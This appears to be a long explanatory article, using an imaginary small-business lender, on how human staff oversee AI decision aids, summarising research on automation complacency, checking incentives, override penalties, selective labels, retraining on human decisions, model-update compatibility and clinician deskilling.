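| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 |

An AI system that finds the answer half the time leaves this employer worse off than having no system. Profit would be 90 if the employee kept up her full effort, but she halves her effort, and profit falls to 70. The system is worth having only if it finds the answer more than 75% of the time.

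The manager could instead leave the final say with the employee. The employee then has more reason to investigate, because she can act on what she finds even if the AI system disagrees. Suppose the system finds the answer half the time, and the employer's favourite option is worth half as much to the employee as her own favourite. Her effort then rises to 75% and the employer's profit to 72.5, which is better than 70 but still below 80.

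Athey and colleagues also conclude that if an employee's effort responds strongly to the quality of the system, a manager may prefer a less reliable system than the technology allows, which they call "unreliable AI". Where the employee has the final say, the manager may even prefer "antagonistic AI", a system biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid needing its advice.

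A lender that chose a worse model to keep its loan officers attentive would have a poor defence to offer a bakery whose loan application it rejected.

The manager who made that choice would be responsible for the extra errors. The theory also leaves out performance pay and assumes that its basic AI system either finds the right answer or gives none. In contrast, a credit model scores every applicant and gets some scores wrong, so an officer's work also helps catch errors. The problem shrinks as a system approaches perfection, because the employee then has little to add.

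### Recruiters with good and bad advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better advice makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software job and judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

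Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI recommendations or recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them what accuracy to expect. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32. The table shows his estimates, which adjust for differences between recruiters and exclude 19 who failed an attention check.

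| AI system's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better system made people less attentive and their decisions worse. The evidence on attention is fairly good, though how often recruiters clicked to reveal more information did not differ significantly. Recruiters with the better system took about as long as those with none, so the weaker system may also have made people slow down.

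The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and its statistical significance there was borderline.

A bigger problem with using this experiment to argue for weaker models is that recruiters with the 85% system would have done better by accepting every recommendation. They would have been right about 85% of the time, but they were right only 74% of the time because they rejected good advice. An employer interested only in accuracy should have let the system decide. Inattention does more harm when employees have useful private information, which these recruiters seem to have lacked.

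### Can an employer pay people to check?

A more recent interview study of how people oversee AI systems, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), supports the idea that people ration their attention. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, they were short of time, the task bored them or they trusted the system. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards. One began checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

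People also seem to gain less from AI advice when it is wrong and they most need to resist it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, on which human judgement should have been most valuable. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI system was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant.

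Organisations can offer a bonus for accuracy, but the results are mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated answers without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that may be due to chance. Among those who had AI assistance, the bonus did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. These raters may have been unable to spot the errors, in which case paying them to try harder would achieve little.

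*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a more selective bonus, paid in the cases where people's judgement should add most, reduced overreliance and improved decisions. The bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. A lender that copied it would have to allow more than four minutes per file and know in advance which files deserved the extra time.

Rewarding employees for checking also becomes more expensive as the model improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon with showing that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly with AI accuracy. Suppose an officer earns a bonus whenever the final decision is right, and checking a file takes effort she values at $2 and catches half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong on 10% of files, checking changes the result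 on 5% of them, so the bonus has to exceed $40 per file to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong on 1% of files, the bonus has to exceed $400.

### When delegating without checking is rational

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She weighs her own reward for success and penalty for failure against the time and effort involved. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

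In the main example of this conflict, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI system at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

If doing a task herself costs a worker 2, delegating it without checking saves her 2 but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. That reduction loses her 1.4, leaving a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves 0.6 in effort costs, so it is 2 worse off.

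Whether she checks depends on how good she is at finding errors. If she could catch only a sixth of them with maximum effort, she would lose 1 by checking and gain about 0.5, so she would not check. If she could catch half of them with maximum effort, she would do best to check somewhat less thoroughly and catch about 42%. She would then be 1.1 better off than if she had done the task herself, and the employer would be 0.6 better off.

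| What the worker does | Worker's gain over doing the task herself | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates without checking, as a poor checker | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Delegates and checks, as a good checker | +1.1 | +0.6 |

Small changes can make workers switch suddenly between these ways of working, and an improvement in the AI system can cause a harmful switch. Consider a faster worker who is very poor at finding errors and for whom the effort of doing the task counts as only 1. With the 65% system, delegating would save her 1 but lose her 1.4, so she does the work herself. If the employer upgrades to a system that succeeds 70% of the time, delegating loses her only 0.7, so she hands over the task without checking the result. The employer ends up 1 worse off than before the upgrade.

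This worker responded sensibly to her incentives, and the new system is better than the one it replaced. A manager looking at her results might wrongly conclude that she had become careless or that the system was defective. The manager should instead question whoever released the upgrade without asking how it would change the work.

Huang and colleagues find that a general bonus for success helps with some workers and backfires with others. Rewarding observable checking makes unchecked delegation less attractive and reduces the harm in their example. This requires observing real checking, and a record that the officer opened the accounts is not enough. In this model, training people to find errors also costs money but is often the cheaper way to meet the employer's standard.

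These calculations use assumed numbers for an imaginary worker. Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. With AI assistance, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173 and was fully correct on 15 cases instead of 17. They present the exercise only as an illustration, and a difference of two cases is too small to show whether AI assistance affected accuracy.

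### Lopsided penalties

So far the officer has faced the same consequences for a bad result whether she followed the model or overrode it. Many workplaces treat the two cases differently. A manager may ask for a written justification of an override that turned out badly, but accept "the model recommended it" as an explanation for an approval that did. Colleagues' blame can add to the official penalty.

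Suppose an officer faces a penalty of 8, in lost bonus and awkward meetings, if she wrongly overrides a model's advice, and a penalty of 2 if she wrongly follows it. She is 70% sure that the model is wrong about a file. If she overrides it, her expected penalty is 30% of 8, or 2.4. If she follows it, her expected penalty is 70% of 2, or 1.4. She therefore follows the advice, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

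| Penalty for a failed override | Penalty for a failed deference | Her belief that the model is wrong | Expected penalty if she overrides | Expected penalty if she follows | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 70% | 2.4 | 1.4 | Follows advice she thinks is wrong |
| 5 | 5 | 70% | 1.5 | 3.5 | Overrides advice she thinks is wrong |
| 2 | 8 | 30% | 1.4 | 2.4 | Overrides advice she thinks is right |

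In general, she overrides only if the probability she gives to the model being wrong exceeds the penalty for a failed override divided by the sum of the two penalties. That threshold is 80% in the first row, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. In Almog's experiment, freelancers responded to a mild form of the third arrangement by rejecting useful advice when an evaluator could see how often they took it.

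Equal penalties are not always right either, because the lender's losses are unequal. Its 8% cut-off makes sense only if a default costs it about 11.5 times what a good loan earns. An officer's penalties could reasonably reflect that difference by depending on whether she approved a bad loan or refused a good one. They should not depend on whether her decision matched the model's recommendation, because that distorts her judgement both when she approves loans and when she refuses them.

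Even a lender with sensible penalties can apply them only to mistakes it discovers. If the officer overrides a refusal and the bakery defaults, the lender records the default under her name. If she overrides an approval and turns away a bakery that would have repaid, the lender cannot see the mistake, because it observes repayment only on loans it makes (the selective labels problem). Her safest course is therefore to refuse whenever she has any doubt, and her manager may take the resulting low default rate as a sign of good judgement.

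## What the outcome records leave out

Suppose 1,000 businesses apply to the lender in one month. The model recommends approving 700 and rejecting 300. The officers follow most of its recommendations, but they approve 60 of those 300 and reject 40 of those 700.

| | Officers approve | Officers reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends approval** | 660 loans, with repayment records | 40 overrides, with no repayment records |
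| **Model recommends rejection** | 60 overrides, with repayment records | 240 rejections, with no repayment records |

A year later, the head of credit wants to know whether the 100 overrides helped. The 60 approvals are easy to assess. Assuming one default wipes out the profit on 11.5 good loans, the officers made money for the lender if 3 of those 60 borrowers defaulted, and lost money if 6 did.

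Nobody can tell from these records whether the 40 rejections were right. If all 40 applicants would have repaid, the officers gave up the profit on 40 good loans. If all 40 would have defaulted, the officers saved the lender a loss equal to the profit on 460 good loans. Even with only 3 defaults among the 60 approvals, the overrides as a whole could have cost the lender as much as the profit on 17.5 good loans or saved it as much as the profit on 482.5. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the head of credit cannot tell from the records whether the overrides helped or hurt.

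The 240 applicants whom both the model and the officers rejected do not affect this comparison, though both may have been wrong about some of them.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. Which cases have recorded outcomes therefore depends on judges' decisions, and those cases are not a random sample.

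In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending, when he was a graduate student. He could check the AI system's advice to reject loans that the loan officers had approved, because the company knew whether those borrowers repaid. It had no repayment records for applicants the officers had rejected but the system would have approved. He points out that a default costs the lender money, while a wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant.

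D'Amour also explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for working out how much a lender can still learn. The more often officers reject applicants whom the model would approve, the less the lender can tell whether they are right to. In the simplest case, the uncertainty in comparing the officers with the model is proportional to the share of such applicants. At the imaginary lender, 40 of them leave a range as wide as the profit on 500 good loans, and 20 would leave a range half as wide.

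### Guessing the missing repayments

The lender could estimate whether the 40 rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants with similar forms. This works if the officers had no relevant information beyond the forms. But an officer might reject a bakery because its landlord is about to redevelop the building, which the form doesn't show. Bakeries with similar forms and secure leases mostly repay, so the estimate would make her decision look like a mistake.

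*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who know more than the data contain. Without further assumptions, its method can give only partial answers. An exact answer requires assuming that the recorded details account for any relevant difference between cases with and without outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of producing an outcome. The second assumption fails if, for example, a lender never approves applicants with very poor scores.

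Testing a model only on approved applicants causes a similar problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests systematically misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of credit models across all applicants. Retraining only on approved loans can also skew the next version, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows.

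Researchers can sometimes get round the gap. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang assessed bail judges' overrides of an algorithm. They had to develop new quasi-experimental methods, because an ordinary report on the defendants each judge released would not have shown how good the overrides were. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

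### What an officer learns about the model

Loan officers form their opinions of the model from the same incomplete results. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses mathematics to examine what such opinions eventually become. They imagine a supervisor who decides a long series of cases, such as whether to perform a biopsy, after seeing a model's recommendation for each. She doesn't know whether the model is better or worse than she is, so she assigns a probability to its being better. She combines that probability with her own impression of each case to decide whether to override the recommendation. Because the stakes are high, she always does what looks best for the patient and never performs a biopsy just to test the model.

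A doctor finds out whether the model was right, and revises her belief about it, only if she performs the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, because the decision-maker checks the model only in cases where she acts. For a loan officer, acting means approving the loan.

The supervisor revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the model is better than she is divided by the probability that it is worse:

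New odds = old odds × (chance that a better model would give this recommendation ÷ chance that a worse model would give it)

Both chances take into account what she now knows about the case, such as that the borrower repaid.

Suppose a better model would recommend approval for 90% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default, while a worse model would recommend it for 60% and 40%. The loan officer judges 75% of each group correctly. She starts with a 50% belief that the model is the better one, and the table shows how one loan application changes that belief.

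| What happens | Her belief that the model is better |
|---|---|
| She approves on the model's advice and the borrower repays | Rises to 60% |
| She approves on the model's advice and the borrower defaults | Falls to 20% |
| She approves against the model's advice and the borrower repays | Falls to 20% |
| She approves against the model's advice and the borrower defaults | Rises to 60% |
| She rejects the application | Stays at 50% |

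Suppose also that nine in ten applicants would repay and that she will accept a default risk of up to 8%. She then follows her own judgement when her belief is below about 34%, and the model's recommendation when it is above about 64%. Between those levels, she approves a loan only if her judgement and the model's recommendation both favour it.

### Trusting a worse model

Suppose the model is worse than the officer, but a run of good loans has persuaded her to follow it every time. Of every 100 applicants, 90 would repay. The model recommends lending to 54 of these and to 4 of the 10 who would default. Her odds that the model is the better of the two rise by a factor of 1.5 with each repayment and fall by a factor of 4 with each default. The repayments easily outweigh the defaults, so she becomes more and more certain that the model is better than she is.

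The best evidence against the model is the 36 sound businesses it told her to reject. She never learns that they were sound.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor can become permanently convinced that a model is better than her own judgement when it is actually worse, if acting is the right choice often enough (more than about 70% of the time with the figures above). But if the model's early recommendations go badly, the officer returns to her own judgement and may correctly conclude that the model is worse. Two equally careful officers using the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions and never change their minds, just because they saw different loans first.

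### Doubting a better model forever

The opposite problem can arise when acting is rarely the right choice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients have cancer and that the model is the better one, with the same accuracy as before. It recommends biopsies for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 9 of the 90 without. A doctor who follows it sees 9 correct recommendations and 9 false alarms, but she doesn't see that it was also right to recommend against a biopsy for 81 patients. A false alarm lowers the odds she gives to the model being the better one much more than a correct recommendation raises them, so she loses faith in an accurate model.

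Once her belief in the model has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to her own judgement. She performs some biopsies that the model advised against, so she sees it being right and wrong both when it recommends a biopsy and when it doesn't. Her trust recovers and she follows the model until false alarms build up again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends. The doctor never ignores the model completely, but she keeps going back to overriding it. With these figures, the cycle occurs if fewer than about 28% of patients need a biopsy.

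They compare this supervisor with two others. One makes every decision alone and only afterwards looks at what the model recommended. The other has to follow the model every time.

| | The model is better, but acting is rarely right | The model is worse, but acting is usually right |
|---|---|---|
| **She decides alone** | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| **She always follows the model** | She wrongly concludes that it is worse | She wrongly concludes that it is better |
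| **She can override the model** | She doubts it forever | She may wrongly conclude that it is better |

The supervisor who decides alone learns the truth because the model does not affect which outcomes she sees. Being able to override the model helps a supervisor somewhat. Without that ability, she is certain to be mistaken in both cases. With it, she stays in doubt indefinitely in one case and may still be mistaken in the other, so she is not a reliable judge of the model.

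Both problems disappear if the supervisor eventually sees every outcome. They also disappear if she learns from the cases where she didn't act by comparing her judgement with the model's recommendation. With the lending figures, a better model would agree with the officer on 70% of all applications and a worse one on only 55%, so the rate of agreement helps distinguish them even when nobody knows who would have repaid. This requires her to know how accurate she is and to form her view independently. If she has already seen the recommendation, she may simply be deferring to it.

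Mistrusting the model is a less satisfactory remedy. In a variation of the theory, the supervisor gives the model's visible mistakes more weight than they deserve. An officer who gave each mistake four times its proper weight would no longer be misled by the worse model in the lending example, but she might permanently dismiss a model that was better.

De Véricourt and Gurkan derived these results mathematically for an idealised supervisor and did not test them on real employees. Still, the results offer an explanation for overrides that does not depend on prejudice against machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a plain-language account from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, makes the same point. If an officer keeps wavering over a good model, a course on overcoming algorithm aversion may not help her, because her problem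 is a lack of information about the cases she rejected.

### Twelve versions later

The theory also assumes that the model stays the same and that the result of a biopsy arrives before the next decision. Neither is true at the lender. By the time the bakery defaults, the lender has updated the model about twelve times since it scored the bakery in March. The officer who hears about the default may trust the current version less because of a mistake by a version that no longer exists.

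The lender makes 720 loans a month, so it will have made about 8,000 more before it has a full year's results from the March version. If that version had a serious fault that later versions inherited, the fault will have affected many of those loans too.

Each version also leaves only 60 overrides that the lender can grade. If 8% of those loans default, that is about 5 defaults, so a difference between 3 under one version and 7 under another could easily be luck. The head of credit could combine a year of results to get a larger sample, but that would average over twelve versions that may have had different faults.

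The lender needs the March version to find out what that version did with the bakery's application. Running the old application through the current version may mislead. If the current version estimates a 9% risk and recommends rejection, the March version might have been faulty, but the economy might also have changed, or the current version might have learned from the bakery's default.

### A naval game with two AI advisers

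People may also blame the wrong decision when a result depends on several decisions in a row. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They recruited 30 video-game players and analysed the results of 26. Each player commanded five aircraft and divided them between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI system advised on defence and another on attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, then received a final score. They played two practice games and then six test games.

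The scores depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend the carrier. Players did best when they sent them late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser's usual strategy was to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later while keeping the same approach to defence. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same attack timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a bad result and changed others instead.

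The paper does not report how often this happened. It does not analyse the questionnaires that asked players whether each adviser had given bad advice. Instead, it infers what players blamed from what they changed, but a player who delayed an attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve. The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. Players could also watch the scores change as they played, so the feedback was not entirely delayed.

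The experiment therefore provides weak evidence about how often people blame the wrong decision, and little evidence about lenders in particular. But its players had an easier task than a head of credit, who has to trace a default back through a year of other decisions and cannot replay the loan.

### What to write down at the time

A lender cannot reconstruct most of what it needs after a default, so it has to keep a record from the start. The record of each decision should contain at least five things.

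| What to record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model version, in a form that still runs | Whether that version really produced the score |
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | Whether the model was working from false information |
| The advice exactly as the officer saw it, including the score, the cut-off and any warnings | What the officer had to go on |
| Whether the officer formed a view before or after seeing the advice, and what it was | Whether the advice may have changed her mind |
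| Her reason for any override, in her own words | Whether she knew something the model didn't |

As D'Amour explains, a lender can rerun a model on an old case and usually knows exactly which inputs the model used. The lender cannot rerun a loan officer's decision, and the officer may also have relied on impressions that nobody wrote down. De-Arteaga and colleagues used recalculated scores to separate the software's mistakes from the call workers' responses to them.

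It is easy to overlook whether an officer made a provisional decision before or after seeing the algorithm's score. A decision entered beforehand gives a reviewer some evidence of what she would have done without the score. Nobody can recover that information once she has seen the score, even by asking her. Entering a provisional decision takes time, though, and an officer with four minutes per file may do it without much thought.

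The loan officer should write down her reason before anyone knows how the loan turned out. After a default, it is easy for her to remember having doubts about the loan. If she has to give a reason only when she overrides the model, following it becomes the easier choice, so it would be fairer to ask for a short reason when she follows it too. The lender should keep the same records for applications it rejects. Those applications have no repayment history, but the records still show how often the officer and the model agreed.

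Even a perfect record cannot contain the outcome of the decision the officer didn't make. This matters little for an approved loan, because the lender knows it would have earned and lost nothing by rejecting the applicant, but it matters a great deal for a rejected one, because the lender can't know whether the applicant would have repaid. In other kinds of work, the outcome of the alternative may be unknown whichever way the decision goes. A child-welfare team that investigates a family, for example, never learns what would have happened if it had stayed away.

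The lender could find out whether a bakery it rejected got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. But the other loan may have been smaller or cheaper, and many rejected applicants never get one. To learn directly whether such applicants would repay, the lender would have to approve some of them, ideally chosen at random, and accept the losses.

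## How the model and the staff change each other

An organisation that seldom learns the right answers often has only its staff's decisions to train its model on. A hospital, for example, may train a diagnostic model on its doctors' diagnoses because finding out what was wrong with every patient would cost too much. The doctors then make new diagnoses after seeing the model's suggestions, and the hospital trains the next version on those diagnoses.

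The imaginary lender trains its model on repayment records, which arrive a year late. It could have fresh data every month if it trained the model to predict its officers' decisions instead. But the model could then learn the officers' mistakes and repeat them in its advice to the officers.

### Training on last month's decisions

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, work out where this process leads. They build on performative prediction, a theory about predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest may cause some of the defaults its model predicted. In the paper's version, the correct answer to each case (the ground truth) stays fixed. A patient has the same disease whatever the model suggests, but the suggestion can change the diagnosis the doctor records.

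In each period, the organisation releases a model, its staff decide cases with the model's help, and the organisation trains the next version to match those decisions. The theory assumes a perfect match, so each new version is exactly as good as the staff were with the previous one. "Good" means close to the ground truth, which the organisation cannot measure.

The result depends on what staff do with a model of a given quality. Sühr and colleagues describe this with what they call the collaborative characteristic function:

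Quality of the staff's decisions = quality of the model + δ

Here δ is the amount of quality that staff add, or take away if δ is negative, and it can differ between models. When δ is zero, the next version will be as good as the current one, and the process has reached a stable point.

Imagine staff who always close half the gap between the model's quality and 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

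| Version | Quality of the model | Quality of the staff's decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.895 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.908 |

Quality keeps rising towards 0.92, the stable point. But a model that started above that point would get worse. If the lender bought a perfect model and retrained it on these officers' decisions, the next three versions would have a quality of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. A manager who noticed the decline might suspect that the officers had become careless, although they were working as before. The fault would lie in the choice to retrain a good model on worse decisions.

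Sühr and colleagues prove that if staff never do worse than the model they are using, quality never falls from one version to the next and eventually levels off. If staff never do better than the model, quality never rises, and it also levels off, possibly at a low level. Real staff may do better than some models and worse than others. Quality can then settle at one of several levels, and the quality of the first version affects which one the organisation reaches.

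Suppose the officers can build on any model with a quality above 0.70, but a worse one confuses them. With each new version, they double the model's distance from 0.70, up to a maximum of 0.92 or down to a minimum of 0.50. If the first version has a quality of 0.72, the later ones reach 0.74, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92. If it has a quality of 0.68, they fall to 0.66, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.50, so a difference of 0.04 in the first version grows to 0.42 by the fifth.

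### A packing puzzle

Sühr and colleagues ran an online experiment with the knapsack problem to see how people respond to models of different quality. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score each attempt as a percentage of the maximum value. The 1,408 participants completed ten puzzles each. The researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289 for analysis.

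Some participants had no help. Others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

| Recommendations | Participants' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| From the 72% model | 89.4% |
| From the 92% model | 92.6% |

People with the weakest model did far better than the model alone and only slightly worse than people with no help, though the second difference may be due to chance. People with the best model scored about half a percentage point higher than that model alone, which may also be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

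That estimate needs some caution because the researchers tested no model better than the 92% one, and cannot tell whether people would have improved on a better model or made its results worse. They also counted how often people found the best possible solution. On that measure, people improved on all six models, so there was no stable point in the range tested.

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on correct solutions and did not retrain any of them on the participants' answers. They gave the models to separate groups of people and used the results to infer what successive versions would do. They call the experiment a proof of concept and accept that models trained on people's answers would probably develop differently.

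The screen also showed participants the value of their own solution and the model's, so they could easily have submitted the better one each time. If they had always done so, the estimated stable point would have been higher. Instead, they sometimes submitted the worse one, and their rejections of the model's recommendation were more likely to be mistakes when the model was better. A loan officer has no such display, because nobody can tell her when she decides which decision is worth more.

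Paying people more for better solutions made no clear difference. Four further groups, also without recommendations, earned a bonus of 0p, 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point they scored above 70%. Their average scores were all between 88.6% and 90%. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who had recommendations, so they could not test whether money changes how people use advice.

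### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A lender that trains its model on officers' decisions will probably test it against those decisions too. The more often the model and the officers agree, the better the model will seem.

Suppose 100 loan applicants would all repay. The first version of the model wrongly recommends refusing 10 of them. The officers accept all 10 recommendations because nobody gets into trouble for refusing a loan. They also refuse another 8 applicants because of their own doubts. The model team trains the second version on these decisions, so it recommends refusing 18 similar applicants the next month. These include most of the applicants the officers would have doubted, so the officers add only 4 refusals of their own that month and 2 the month after.

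| Version | Sound applicants the model would approve | Sound applicants the officers approve | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82 | 92% |
| 2 | 82 | 78 | 96% |
| 3 | 78 | 76 | 98% |

By the third version, the model and the officers agree on 98 files out of 100, and both are less accurate than they were at the start. The lender could not see this in its records, because they would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid a loan. If someone questioned the refusals, each group could use the other's mistakes to defend its own. The officers could say that the model had recommended nearly all of the refusals, and the model team could say that the model matches the judgement of experienced officers.

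Sühr and colleagues recommend that organisations check the quality of human decisions before training a model on them. A hospital could ask outside experts to confirm some diagnoses, or follow up with patients to see whether the diagnoses were right. At the least, it should train the model only on decisions it has good reason to trust.

The lender can avoid copying its officers' opinions by going back to training the model on repayment records, despite the delay. The officers still influence the model, because they decide which loans it can learn from.

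### A better model and a worse team

Staff also learn where a model tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 20 of every 100 files, all from restaurants less than a year old, and the officers have learned to check those files carefully and correct every error. A new version of the model is wrong on only 15 files, all from seasonal businesses. The officers keep checking the young restaurants and trusting the model on everything else. The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the accuracy of the final decisions has fallen from 100% to 85%.

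A reviewer of those 15 files would find that an officer had accepted bad advice without checking it. But a month earlier, it was sensible not to check beach cafés. The person who released the new version without finding out where its errors were, or without telling the officers, is more accountable than the officer.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a way to measure this problem:

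Compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

The new version in the example gets 65 of the old version's 80 correct files right, so its score is 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.81. If its 15 errors had all been among the young restaurants, the score would have been 1, and the officers would still have caught every error.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game in which workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the object judged perfectly another way, with no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong,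 such as blue squares.

The game had 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they earned less than they would have with the old version. Their results recovered once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

The lender's officers would find it much harder to recover than the workers in the game, who saw the result of each decision immediately and faced only one change in the pattern of errors. The officers wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, while the model changes every month.

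Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained credit-risk models on 200 past cases, then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but they misjudged about a third of the cases the old versions had got right (their compatibility scores were 0.66 and 0.63, depending on the type of model). A monthly update adds much less data, so it may change a model less.

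The model team can reduce the problem by penalising each new error during training. A larger penalty makes updates more compatible but can make them less accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later ones reduced it more.

Telling staff about updates may also help, but an officer who knows only that the model has changed will not know which files to check. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people who cannot see how a model's reasoning has changed will take longer to adjust, and may not realise that they need to. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

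The way a machine adapts can also affect how people behave. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments of 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden actions of a machine with a different goal. The result they settled on was better for the person when the machine adjusted quickly to the person's movements than when it adjusted slowly. With another learning method, the machine steered the result to the one that best met its own goal, which left the person worse off even though they were still responding sensibly to the bar.

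A loan decision is very different from this game, so the experiments are a poor guide to how large such effects would be at a lender. But they show that the designer of a learning system can change people's behaviour just by changing how the system learns. If officers' habits shift after the model team changes its retraining method, the officers are not necessarily the cause.

### Doctors on days without AI

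Using a model may also change what staff can do without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

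| Examinations | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The six-point fall seen in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect the doctors had come to rely on the AI system and were less motivated and focused without it.

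The fall in detection rates may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in ways the adjustments missed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

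Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply redirect their attention when a machine takes over part of a task. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong. They suggested regular practice without AI, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

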